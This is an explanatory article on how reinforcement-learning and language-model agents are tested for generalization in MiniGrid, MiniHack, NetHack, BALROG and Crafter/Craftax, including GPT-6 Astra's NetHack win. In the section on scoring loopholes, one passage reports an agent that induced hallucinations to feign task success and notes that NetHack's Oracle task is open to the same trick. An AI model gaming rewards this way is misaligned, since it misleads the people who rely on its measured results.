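| Go to the red ball among grey boxes | 8,400–12,400 | 15,900–17,400 |
| Go to the red ball among objects of any colour | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| Go to the object named in the instruction | 149,000–193,000 | 0.9–1.1 million |
| Put one named object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2.2–2.7 million |

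All four tasks take place in a single small room. On BossLevel, an agent that had a million demonstrations succeeded in 77% of episodes.

Training first on an easier task did not always help. Agents needed 341,000 to 409,000 demonstrations to learn to go to a named object in a maze of nine rooms. Training them first with named objects in one room reduced this to 183,000 to 216,000, but training them first in a maze with only one object increased it to 444,000 to 602,000. An agent can ignore the instruction in that maze, which may be why training there did not help.

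These experiments measure how fast agents learn. They drew test episodes from the same distribution as the training episodes, so they do not show whether an agent can follow an instruction that combines words in a way it did not see in training.

### MiniHack's description files

MiniHack, which Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021) introduced in *MiniHack the Planet*, gives researchers the contents of NetHack without the full game. These include more than 580 types of monster and 450 items, according to Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024). Researchers describe a dungeon in a file, which they write in NetHack's description language or generate through a Python interface. In each episode, the game randomly fills in anything the file leaves unspecified.

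One short file describes a game of hide-and-seek:

1. Draw an empty room of 11 × 9 squares.
2. Turn 33% of the floor into clouds, which block the view, and then 25% of the remaining floor into trees, which block movement as well.
3. Clear two wandering paths between opposite corners, so that every corner can be reached.
4. Put an apple on a random square in a chosen part of the room.
5. Shuffle a list of six classes of monster and a list of three corners. Place a monster of the first class in the first corner and the exit staircase in the last.
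6. Start the agent in the fourth corner.

The file specifies the monster's class but not its species, so the game picks the species. A researcher could edit one line to train agents on three of the six classes and test them on the other three.

Some edits have side effects. The trees replace only floor that the clouds have left, so they cover about 17% of the room before the paths are cleared. Raising the share of clouds from 33% to 60% would cut the trees to 10%, and a change in the agent's score could then come from the extra clouds or the lost trees.

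### What the MiniHack agents failed to learn

Samvelyan trained agents with IMPALA and, on the navigation tasks, with two methods that reward exploration. Each task had five training runs. Many tasks come in several versions, which shows where learning stops:

| Task | Agents made progress | Agents made no progress |
|---|---|---|
| Find a key and unlock a door | 5 × 5 room | 15 × 15 room |
| Kill a monster with a wand | wand already in the pack | wand on the floor, and an exit to reach afterwards |
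| Cross two rooms | plain, or with monsters, lava or a locked door | all of these at once |
| Cross four rooms | plain, or with monsters | with lava, locked doors, or everything at once |

The agents also earned no reward on the hardest river crossing, where they had to push boulders into the water to build a bridge while avoiding lava and monsters.

The failure in the larger key room more likely reflects a lack of reward during training than the inability to generalize at scale that Samvelyan infers. An agent acting almost at random in a large room hardly ever picks up the key, opens the door and reaches the stairs in one episode, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. The agents failed in training too, and they trained and were tested on the full level distribution, so nothing was held out. For tests of generalization, Samvelyan recommends a limited set of training seeds, as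 in Procgen.

One experiment did test agents on a different level distribution from the one they trained on. It used PAIRED, a level-selection method in which a second network designs levels that one agent can solve better than another. The designer could place only walls, lava, a monster and a locked door in a 5 × 5 room. The agent trained in these rooms improved at the two-room task that included every hazard. Agents trained directly on that task had made no progress.

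### Holding out pairs of colours and objects

MiniGrid's "go to" mission uses six colours and three types of object (key, ball and box), which makes 18 pairs. If a researcher holds out the red key, the green ball and the blue box, the agent trains on the other 15 pairs and still sees every colour with at least two types and every type in five colours. The held-out pairs then test combinatorial interpolation, because they combine familiar values in new ways. Of the 816 ways to hold out three pairs, 810 keep every colour and type in training, and the other six remove one colour altogether.

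The choice of test room decides what a high score means. In a room with one object, as in GoToObj, an agent succeeds without reading the instruction. If the target is the only red object, an agent can ignore the word "key". A better room contains a red key, a green ball, a red ball and a green key, and the researcher asks for each of them in different episodes. The first two are held-out pairs and the last two are familiar. If the episode ends at the first object the agent reaches, different policies would have these success rates:

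| What the agent does | Held-out target | Familiar target |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both colour and type | 100% | 100% |
| Uses only colour, or only type | 50% | 50% |
| Uses colour and prefers unfamiliar objects | 100% | 0% |
| Knows the 15 training pairs as units and otherwise guesses | 25% | 100% |
| Picks an object at random | 25% | 25% |

Without the familiar targets, the agent that prefers unfamiliar objects would look perfect. Ending the episode when the agent chooses a wrong object also matters, because otherwise an agent could visit all four objects in turn and succeed every time, with only a somewhat lower reward for taking longer.

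Perfect scores in both columns would show that the agent can combine a known colour with a known type, at least for these pairs. MiniGrid supplies colour and type as separate numbers, so the scores would not show whether the agent could identify them from an image.

A low score on held-out pairs is informative only if the agent does well on familiar pairs in new layouts. Otherwise, it may have memorized the training rooms. The input format can also produce a misleadingly low score. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues point out that a program can encode each "go to" mission as one of 18 binary inputs. The inputs for the three held-out missions are never on during training, so the agent can't learn what they mean. Encoding the colour and the type separately avoids this.

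Thousands of layouts would still test only three pairs, and one of those pairs might happen to be easy. Six experiments, each holding out a different three pairs, would cover all 18.

### Changing the lava at test time

Agents learn shortcuts even in worlds this small. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. The agent trained on one layout of DistShift, a MiniGrid task with a goal and strips of lava. It learned to follow the wall, which led to the goal in the top right corner. When the layout changed, it still followed the wall and got stuck at the lava, in one level after walking past the goal. After training on random layouts, the agent avoided the lava and reached the goal in both levels shown.

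*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes two generators based on DistShift. In RandDistShift, the agent and the goal start at opposite edges of the board with random lava between them. A difficulty parameter δ controls the amount of lava, and the generator guarantees a safe path. In SwordShieldMonster, the agent must collect a sword and a shield, in either order, before it reaches a monster. If it arrives missing either item, the episode ends with no reward.

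| Experiment | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| RandDistShift, first version | unlimited, crossing left to right or back, δ = 0.35 | crossing up or down, δ from 0.25 to 0.55 |
| RandDistShift, later version | 1 to 100 levels or unlimited, δ = 0.4 | δ from 0.25 to 0.55 |
| SwordShieldMonster | 50 levels, δ = 0.4 | δ from 0.25 to 0.55 |

The first version comes from *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), whose tests vary the board's orientation and δ. Turning the board gives levels that the training generator can never produce, while changing δ mostly alters how often each arrangement of lava appears. The tests at δ = 0.35 are the cleanest because only the orientation differs from training. Zhao reports that planning agents generalized significantly better outside their training tasks when they could focus on the few objects relevant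 to the next decision.

SwordShieldMonster also tests how a planner handles irreversible steps. The agent can't drop the sword after picking it up, so no plan can lead back to a state without it. RandDistShift has no irreversible steps, and *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) treats RandDistShift as the part of SwordShieldMonster in which the agent already holds both items. Zhao found that most planning agents pursue impossible targets they generate themselves, and that teaching them to reject these targets improved their performance significantly.

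In a gridworld, researchers can also measure how much two level distributions differ. *DRED* (2024) does this by counting how often each kind of tile occurs at each distance from the goal. In its MiniGrid experiments with several level-selection methods, agents did well on the levels their method generated but poorly on both the intended training levels and the test levels. The generalization gap stayed near zero throughout.

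### Predicting generalization from an agent's weights

Small worlds also take so little compute that researchers can train thousands of agents. Moulin and Elbers, whose CoinRun tests were discussed earlier, wanted to predict an agent's score on new levels from its network weights alone. They trained 3,000 agents on CoinRun, each on 20 levels, and another set on MiniGrid's SimpleCrossing, where the agent must find the gaps in a few walls. Each SimpleCrossing agent trained on a single layout, and its score was its average reward on 1,000 new levels.

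They then trained two kinds of network to predict these scores. One read the raw weights as if they were an image, and the other read summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores:

| Predictor | SimpleCrossing | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Summary statistics | 0.89 | 0.57 |

A correlation of 0.94 accounts for about 89% of the variation in scores, and one of 0.42 for about 18%. When the team rewarded PPO during training for a high predicted score, performance on new levels improved in both environments, averaged over 30 agents.

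The SimpleCrossing correlation is probably inflated. The task has so few layouts that Moulin and Elbers added random noise to the observations to make the test levels new, but a layout from training still has its gaps in the same places when the noise changes. They also trained on single layouts to get a wide range of scores, including zero, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation.

### Do the results carry over to richer worlds?

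The drop from SimpleCrossing to CoinRun illustrates the main objection to gridworlds, that a finding may depend on their simplicity. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues tested transfer directly from MiniGrid to Miniworld, a companion library with first-person 3D views. They trained a PPO agent to go to a named object in MiniGrid, then copied parts of its network into a new agent before training it on the same task in 3D. Copying the critic improved learning by 4%, measured by total reward over 200,000 steps. Copying the actor made learning 9% worse, and copying both the actor and the part that reads the mission made it 21% worse.

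This is weak evidence for the objection, because the agent sees very different images in the two libraries and the copied weights had adapted to the images from only one. The objection is about conclusions, such as which of two methods generalizes better, and those could carry over even if the weights do not.

Zhao replies that the simplicity is deliberate. Procgen's scores don't separate errors in reading the picture from bad decisions. RandDistShift and SwordShieldMonster show the whole board in a simple form, so a failure is much more likely to come from poor reasoning. Failures in a gridworld are therefore more informative than successes. An agent that can't combine "red" and "key" when it receives them as separate numbers will probably not do better from raw images, but an agent that succeeds may still fail when it has to find them in a picture.

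Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues recommend MiniGrid for the early development of a method and harder environments such as Crafter once it has matured. MiniHack can fill the gap between them, since researchers can rebuild a MiniGrid task there and add monsters or lava one at a time. The rebuilt tasks are not identical, because doors in MiniHack sometimes fail to open and NetHack's keys have no colours. A MiniGrid split that holds out the red key would therefore have to use some other property in MiniHack.

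## NetHack as a test of generalization

NetHack, the game that supplies MiniHack's monsters and items, has been in development since 1987. To win, or "ascend," the player descends through about fifty floors of a dungeon, takes the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, carries it back up and offers it to a god. The program generates most floors anew for each game, and a player who dies must start again with a new character. A winning game can last tens or hundreds of thousands of turns. People take years to master NetHack without outside guides, according to *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a set of game benchmarks for language models.

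Much of the difficulty comes from hundreds of rules that affect one another. A player who picks up a dead cockatrice with bare hands turns to stone. A player with gloves can wield the corpse to turn monsters to stone, but dies if they fall into a pit while holding it. Some facts also change from game to game. The program shuffles the labels on scrolls, so a label that marks a teleportation scroll in one game may mark a scroll that destroys the player's armour in the next.

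In NetHack, a "dungeon level" is a single floor. The equivalent of a level in other testbeds is the whole dungeon that one seed produces, together with the starting character.

### The NetHack Learning Environment

The NetHack Learning Environment, which Facebook AI Research and several universities released in 2020, connects the original game to standard reinforcement learning software. At each step, the agent receives a 21 × 79 grid of numbers that encode what the screen shows on each square. It also receives the latest message, the character's inventory, and statistics such as health and depth. The first version had 93 actions, with 16 for movement and 77 for other commands, such as eating or kicking. After some commands, the agent needs another action to answer a prompt, such as which item to eat.

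Researchers can fix the seeds or let each episode start with new ones. The environment came with seven tasks. In the simplest, the agent has to find the stairs down. Five others reward it for reaching the stairs with its pet, eating, collecting gold, exploring, or finding the Oracle, a character who lives on one of the fifth to ninth floors. The seventh task, which became the usual one for comparing methods, rewards every increase in the game's score.

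The NetHack Learning Environment suggested a training budget of a billion steps, or a million games if an average game lasts 1,000 steps. Its baselines used IMPALA, with and without a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They learned to handle the early part of the game, but none could reliably find the Oracle.

Küttler et al. (2020) also trained agents on limited sets of NetHack seeds and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on few seeds did well on those and poorly on new ones, but the gap was narrow by about 1,000 seeds. In CoinRun, a far simpler game, overfitting was still noticeable at 16,000 levels. This doesn't mean that generalizing is easier in NetHack. A NetHack dungeon is much bigger than a CoinRun level and harder to memorize, and the gap is small partly because agents that die on the upper floors play badly on both training and test seeds.

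Under the usual protocol, every training episode draws a new dungeon from a practically unlimited supply. The agent almost never sees the same dungeon twice, so its training score already measures performance on new dungeons, and memorizing a map gains it nothing. But the rules are the same in every game, so an agent can memorize facts such as that cockatrices are dangerous. The protocol is therefore an in-distribution test of whether a single policy can cope with any dungeon the generator makes under one fixed set of rules.

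The designers would consider the environment solved if an agent ascended in ten consecutive games, without retries, on unseen seeds and with randomly chosen characters. They thought this was out of reach for the foreseeable future and recommended comparing scores in the meantime.

### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

A NetHack competition at the NeurIPS 2021 conference accepted any kind of program, including hand-written rules and trained neural networks. Entrants could not set the seed, and each finalist played thousands of games with randomly assigned characters. The organizers ranked the programs by number of wins and then by median score, which a few lucky games can't raise. No program came close to winning a game, so the median decided the result.

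Hand-written programs took the top places in the competition. According to the organizers, the best had almost three times the median score of the best learned agent. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the ratio at over four. At the time, neural networks had overtaken hand-written programs in most other games.

The winning program, AutoAscend, may have outperformed learned agents because it had players' existing knowledge built in, such as which corpses are safe to eat. A learned agent has to discover this from rewards that often arrive long after the decisions that led to them. AutoAscend's structure may also have helped. It first chooses a strategy, such as exploring or fighting, and then selects individual moves according to that strategy, whereas a standard network picks every keystroke separately.

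Piterbarg and colleagues tested the second explanation by changing AutoAscend's code to record which strategy it was following. They then trained networks on these games to imitate both its strategy choices and its moves. They also tried larger networks and combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Their best agents beat the median score of earlier neural agents by 127% with imitation alone and by 25% when the agents could also practise in the game. They still scored below AutoAscend, and the team found that more data and larger networks would not be enough to catch up.

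Forgetting was another obstacle. Every game begins on the upper floors, so an agent that has learned from recorded games can lose what it knew about the lower floors during reinforcement learning, before it reaches them again. In 2024, Wołczyk and colleagues added methods that preserve the earlier skills. For one character, the human monk, they raised the best neural score from about 5,000 points to over 10,000.

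### Points without progress

All these comparisons use NetHack's score, which measures something other than progress towards winning. On the first 20 floors, its main terms are

$$\text{score} \approx G + 50\,(d-1) + 4E$$

where *G* is the gold the player has gained, *d* is the deepest floor reached and *E* is the number of experience points, which come mostly from killing monsters. A monster of strength 5 gives at least 5² + 1 = 26 experience points and so adds at least 104 to the score, while going down a floor adds 50. An agent that kills ten such monsters near the surface earns at least 1,040 points, which is more than the 950 for descending from the first floor to the twentieth. Descending is also far more dangerous.

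An agent trained to maximize the score therefore has good reason to stay near the top of the dungeon and fight. Some expert players, by contrast, try to win with as low a score as possible. The ratio of three or four in the Challenge means that AutoAscend collected more points, but it doesn't measure how much closer AutoAscend came to the Amulet.

Rewards for specific goals also have loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations in a video game to feign success. NetHack's Oracle task is open to this trick because it counts as complete when the Oracle's symbol appears next to the agent, and a hallucinating character sees each monster as a random other one, which can be the Oracle.

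### How BALROG measures progress

Paglieri and colleagues replaced the score with a measure based on records of human games. It uses the deepest floor *d* and the highest experience level *x* that the player reached, where the experience level is the character's rank and rises with experience points. Each value has its own percentage, roughly the share of human players who went on to win after getting that far. The agent's progress is the larger of the two:

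$$\text{progress} = \max\{\,f(d),\; g(x)\,\}$$

The starting position counts as 0% and ascending as 100%. If the fifth floor were worth 2% and experience level 8 were worth 4%, an agent that had reached both would get 4%. Killing weak monsters for points no longer helps much, because the percentages stay low until a character reaches an experience level that winners usually reach. The measure still overstates the chance of winning for an agent that dives down the stairs with a weak character, because human players rarely reach those floors unprepared.

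BALROG tests language models without training them on the game. At each step, the model gets a short explanation of the game, a written description of its surroundings, a text map and the last 16 observations, and answers with one action. In late 2024, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% progress, with a standard error of 0.40, according to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page. GPT-4o came second with 0.37% and a standard error of 0.37.

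Those figures come from five games per model. When the average of several non-negative numbers equals its standard error, all but one of the numbers must be zero. GPT-4o therefore made about 1.85% progress in one game and no measurable progress in the other four. Llama 3.1 70B (0.35 ± 0.35) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.31 ± 0.31) also made measurable progress in only one game each, so the order of these three models means very little.

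The models' knowledge of the game was much better than their play. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described rotten food as very dangerous when asked. Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". Ignorance of the rules is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores.

### Giving language models ready-made skills

Part of the problem was that the models had to choose every keystroke. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, wrote 78 small programs for common activities, such as exploring a floor, fighting a nearby monster or escaping in an emergency. A model that chooses "explore" hands control to the program, which makes the individual moves until it finishes or something unexpected happens. The team compared 14 models that could use only basic actions, only these skills, or both:

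| Average over 14 models | Basic actions | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Game score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest floor | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached the fourth floor in 84% of games with skills and 3% without them. This supports the view that structure was one of AutoAscend's advantages, since the skills structure a language model's choices roughly as AutoAscend's strategies structure its own. But the skills also contain human knowledge of how to explore and fight, so the experiment doesn't separate structure from knowledge. Even with skills, the models typically died near the third floor.

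Cupiał and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 4B, on NetHack with PPO. The models with skills gained 7.2 times as many floors as those with basic actions. Both groups had the same number of decisions, but one skill can involve many moves, so the models with skills also saw more of the game.

### GPT-6 Astra's win

On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, describes this as the first recorded win by a language model, as far as he could determine. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie in version 3.6.7 on the public server Hardfought, and won in 37,140 turns on its third attempt. Its first attempt had come close to winning.

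Kenny had spent some time on the problem. In January he was designing an interface by hand, trying out different models in it and watching them struggle. For the winning run he wrote no code at all and did not even read Astra's. The model built its own harness, which is the software that connects it to the game:

- It read the game through a text terminal, with some of the information put into a more structured form.
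- It could send several actions at once, with safeguards against repeating a key blindly.
- It wrote helper programs for tedious parts of the game.
- It kept notes in files instead of relying on one enormous conversation.

The run was open book, and Astra had access to NetHack's source code, which specifies the exact effect of every item. Like a person playing on the server, Astra could start a new game after a death but could not restore an old one, because the server deletes the character.

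It is unclear how much of the improvement from GPT-5's early deaths to a win came from the model and how much from the harness. The models in BALROG had no notes and could see only their last 16 observations, a serious limit in a game where the player may need to remember a locked vault for 10,000 turns. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, suggest how large the harness's effect could be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with a harness that carries forward only notes the model selects, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its earlier reasoning.

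The helper programs also blur the 2021 Challenge's distinction between symbolic players, whose rules people wrote, and neural networks, which learned from rewards. Astra is a neural network, but it wrote part of its own symbolic player.

Astra won one of three games, which is compatible with a true win rate of anything from about 1% to 90%. The environment's designers asked for ten wins in a row. An agent that won 90% of its games would manage this only about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and an agent that won a third of its games would have about a one in 59,000 chance. The designers also asked for random characters, whereas a Valkyrie is one of the easiest to play.

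### Antithesis and the value of going back

Hand-written programs had won NetHack earlier. BotHack, a rule-based program, won an older version of the game in 2015. Four years later, another program won by using a cluster of rented computers to predict the game's random numbers, rather than by playing well. *SWAGGINZZZ*, its creators' account, describes a win in 2,087 turns and just over seven minutes, most of which a human helper spent looking for a fountain. A player who can predict the random numbers knows the outcome of every apparently random event in advance, and can change which event comes next by taking small actions that use up a number. The maintainers soon closed the loophole. The win depended on the game's random number formula and would not have carried over to a version with a better-hidden seed.

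Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) report a far higher success rate in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*. They work for Antithesis, a company that finds software bugs by running programs under a huge number of different conditions. In November 2026, its system could find a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds, with a median time of under two minutes in those games. Ryan and colleagues say the system works for any kind of character, and they describe earlier wins by bots and AI systems, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that involved lucky seeds and beginner-friendly characters.

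In Antithesis's system, someone writes a partial description of how to play, in this case with help from AI agents, and an automatic search fills in the rest. The company runs the game inside a deterministic hypervisor, a simulated computer in which the same inputs always produce the same result, so the search, unlike a player on a server, can return to an earlier moment in a game and try something else. Antithesis also isn't limited to what a player would see on the screen, because it runs the program itself and has long measured which parts of NetHack's code a game reaches.

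Being able to return to an earlier point in the game removes most of the difficulty that permanent death creates. Suppose a game contains 50 dangerous moments and the player has a 90% chance of surviving each. A player who can't go back wins 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of games. A player who can return to just before each danger needs, on average, about 50 / 0.9 ≈ 56 attempts at these moments to finish the game. Real dangers are less regular, and a mistake may turn fatal only much later, but a search can then go further back.

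| | GPT-6 Astra | Antithesis |
|---|---|---|
| Result | one win in three games | a win found on nearly 80% of seeds |
| Character | dwarven Valkyrie | any |
| Method | language model with its own notes and programs | search guided by a partial description of play |
| After a death | new game in a new dungeon | back to an earlier moment in the same game |

Antithesis finds a sequence of actions that wins on each seed. The sequence is useless in any other dungeon, and sticky actions would probably ruin it, as they did the Brute's memorized button presses. The description of how to play, together with the search, does carry over to new seeds. Their success on so many dungeons and characters is strong evidence that this combination is general. It does not show how often the description would win a game on the first try, which is what a zero-shot test of a policy measures. A longer search might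 also win on the 20% of seeds without a win in five minutes.

### Players who have read about the game

Language models have been trained on much of what NetHack players have written about the game over decades, so the rules are already familiar to them when they enter a new dungeon, even though the map is not. A reinforcement learning agent that starts from nothing has to learn both the rules and the map. If it learns only by playing, it can discover that touching a cockatrice is fatal only by dying that way, probably many times.

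Reading even helps with the parts of the game that the generator shuffles. Scroll labels differ in every game, but base prices don't, and in version 3.6 the scroll of identify is the only one with a base price of 20 gold pieces. A player who has read this can recognize the scroll in a shop at once. Shuffling therefore tests whether an agent without that knowledge can experiment and remember the results, but it partly tests recall in an agent that has read about the game.

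Knowing the rules isn't enough to win, since GPT-4o also knew them and died on the upper floors. Astra had to apply them over 37,140 turns without a fatal mistake, in a dungeon that no guide describes. Its win shows that a model can close the knowing-doing gap for at least one whole game. The win can't show whether the model would have discovered the rules by itself. Taking away the source code wouldn't answer that question, because the model would still remember what it read in training.

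A more informative test would keep the generator and change the rules, for example by making cockatrices harmless and some other common monster deadly to touch. If a model's results fell sharply on the altered game and recovered slowly, the model would have relied mostly on what it had read. An agent trained from scratch would be a useful comparison because it should find neither version easier. The researcher would have to check that the altered game is about as hard as the original, a problem that also affected *AutoEnv*'s games with misleading descriptions.

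Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it would adapt to some extent. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation of its own. But ARC-AGI-3's games have far fewer rules than NetHack, and a wrong guess in them has much less serious consequences.

Agents that learn only by playing can also do well, given enough practice. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) reports an agent that started with no knowledge and reached 71% of the maximum return after 20 billion steps in Craftax, a survival game with NetHack-style dungeons. *Slay the Spire*, a card game that generates a new series of fights and rewards for each run, allows a closer comparison between the two kinds of player. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes a program that began with almost no knowledge of how the game works and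 played about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer. It then won 90 of 100 games at the hardest difficulty, without access to the seed.

*How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) found that leading language models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and at most 20% at the hardest. Amber Eye is therefore well ahead of the language models at the hardest setting, although the two tests may differ in details such as the choice of character. Amber Eye also has an advantage unrelated to learning, since it examines up to 262,000 possible positions before each move, using a fast copy of the game that its developer programmed with the correct rules.

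## Crafter and Craftax: counting achievements

Many laboratories could not run the billion training steps suggested for NetHack. Hafner designed Crafter as a smaller test of many of the same skills, with training runs that take less than a day on a single GPU. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and tries not to starve. Crafter is a flat, simplified version of Minecraft, which Hafner considered too complex for the methods of 2021. A team of AI agents has since completed Minecraft, as Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*.

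### Twenty-two achievements

Each episode takes place in a new world of 64 × 64 squares. The agent sees a small image showing its inventory and only the 9 × 7 squares around it. It chooses among 17 actions. It has up to nine health points and loses them when a monster attacks or when its food, water or energy runs out. The episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps.

The 22 achievements range from collecting a sapling to mining a diamond, and many depend on others. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which the agent makes from wood, coal and iron and can make only near a table and a furnace. Building the furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe. Eating a plant is hard because the agent has to plant a sapling and keep monsters away from it for hundreds of steps until it ripens.

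The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one regained. These health rewards and penalties never add up to a whole point, so rounding the return up gives the number of achievements. A return of 13.4, for example, means 14 achievements and six missing health points.

Hafner allows each agent one million steps and sets no levels aside for testing. The success rate for an achievement is the share of all training episodes in which the agent unlocked it. As in NetHack, the agent is scored on unfamiliar maps, but the rates also include its first episodes, when it acts almost at random.

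### How the score works

Crafter's score combines the success rates *s*₁ to *s*₂₂, in percent, into one number:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

In a game with two achievements, an agent with success rates of 100 and 0 would score √(101 × 1) − 1 ≈ 9. An agent with rates of 50 and 50 would score √(51 × 51) − 1 = 50. The ordinary average is 50 in both cases.

Hafner wanted the score to favor agents that explore widely. He considered it a meaningful improvement to find a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of none, but not to raise the success rate for wood from 90% to 95%. The formula gives more weight to whatever the agent finds hard, so nobody has to rank the achievements by difficulty. It also suits agents trained without Crafter's rewards, because they may stop repeating a task once it is no longer new to them.

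The weighting is extreme at the low end, where going from 0% to 1% counts as much as going from 49.5% to 100%. It also depends on the unit. If the formula used fractions instead of percentages, the agent with rates of 100% and 0% would score 41% instead of 9%.

Agents train to maximize return rather than the score, and the two measures can rank them differently. In Hafner's first experiments, Rainbow had a higher return than PPO (5.0 against 4.2) but a slightly lower score (4.3% against 4.6%).

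The score doesn't show whether an agent can unlock several achievements in the same episode. An agent that makes an iron sword in half its episodes and eats a plant in the other half has the same two success rates as one that does both in half its episodes and neither in the rest.

Success rates can also depend heavily on early training, because they are calculated over episodes rather than steps. Suppose an agent trains for 1 million steps, and its episodes last 200 steps in the first half and 1,000 in the second. It plays 2,500 early episodes and 500 late ones. If it never unlocks an achievement in the first half but does so in every episode of the second, its success rate for that achievement is 17%.

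### Agents against human experts

Five experts read the instructions, practised for several hours and then played 100 games in total. They unlocked all 22 achievements in five games, found a diamond in 12 and ate a plant in eight. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to beat the experts' average return with an agent limited to a million steps. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result since.

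| Player | Return, % of maximum | Score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 10 | 1.6 |
| PPO (2021) | 19 | 4.6 |
| DreamerV2 (2021) | 41 | 10.0 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 53 | 14.5 |
| Dedieu and colleagues (2025) | 67 | 27.9 |
| Kim and colleagues (2026) | 72 | 35.6 |
| Human experts | 65 | 50.5 |

The 2025 figures come from Kim and colleagues' comparison; Dedieu and colleagues themselves report a return of 69.7%. Both teams used Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs faster and has nearly the same rules.

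The last four agents in the table all learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. This lets them train in imagined games and learn more from each real step. But objects tend to duplicate, vanish or turn into something else in long imagined games. Kim and colleagues reduced these errors by having the model copy pieces of the previous picture and generate new ones only where needed. When they added this to their own reproduction of the 2025 agent with the same settings, the return rose from 68.6% to 72.5% and the score from 27.2% to 35.6%.

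Agents have therefore passed the experts on return but not on score, partly because researchers measure an agent's return at the end of training but its score over the whole of training. The experts' score includes only games they played after practising. Kim and colleagues' agent had a score of 20.1% halfway through training, and its final score of 35.6% still includes those weaker early games. This makes the score a poor basis for judging whether a fully trained agent has a narrower range of skills than a person.

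### A billion steps instead of a million

Hafner set the limit because a larger budget would turn the benchmark into a comparison of computing resources. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) consider the limit very restrictive, since Atari agents usually get 200 million steps per game. They argue that it has made Crafter largely a test of sample efficiency.

Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter, runs on a GPU about 250 times as fast as the original. A PPO agent reached 90% of the maximum return in a billion steps, which took 51 minutes. The detailed results are for PPO with memory. That agent reliably unlocked every achievement except collecting diamonds, which it did fairly often, and eating plants, which it did very rarely.

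Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, went much further and trained a PPO agent without memory for 100 billion steps. The table shows how often it unlocked some of the achievements, in percent of episodes:

| Achievement | 1 million steps | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 18 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
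| Collect iron | 0 | 77 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 53 |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 0 | 35 | 74 | 97 | 94 | 26 |
| Collect a diamond | 0 | 1 | 15 | 31 | 42 | 12 |
| Eat a plant | 0 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 53 | 8 |

After a million steps this agent does very poorly, partly because its settings suit long runs. It gathers 65,536 steps of experience before each update to its network, so it had made only 15 updates by then. After a billion steps it unlocked 19 of the 22 achievements in an average episode. Ranking methods at a million steps therefore mostly compares how fast they learn, and a method near the bottom may do very well with more training.

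### Nine floors and 65 achievements

Because Craftax-Classic left so little room for improvement, Matthews and colleagues made a harder game, Craftax, with elements from NetHack. The agent starts above ground, in a world much like Crafter's, and can climb down ladders through eight more generated floors. On the last floor, it has to defeat waves of every enemy in the game. Craftax has 19 kinds of creature instead of three, and a way of fighting that works on one floor may fail on the next. The agent usually needs a ranged weapon against creatures in the water, and magic or an enchanted sword against fire elementals. An episode can last 100,000 steps.

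Potions in Craftax come in six colours, and the game reshuffles their six effects in every episode, with 720 possible arrangements. An agent therefore has to try the potions and remember what each one did, much as with NetHack's scrolls.

The 65 achievements (67 by Cornelisse's count) are worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points, depending on their difficulty. In early experiments, Matthews and colleagues gave 1 point for each. Agents usually died quickly in the dungeon, so they learned to stay out of it. The higher rewards make the risk worthwhile. The maximum is 226 points, and researchers usually report the return as a percentage of this maximum instead of calculating Crafter's score.

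The standard budget is a billion steps, which would take a person more than six years of continuous play. One of the game's designers, who knew the rules well and could think as long as needed before each action, needed about five hours of play to achieve a perfect run.

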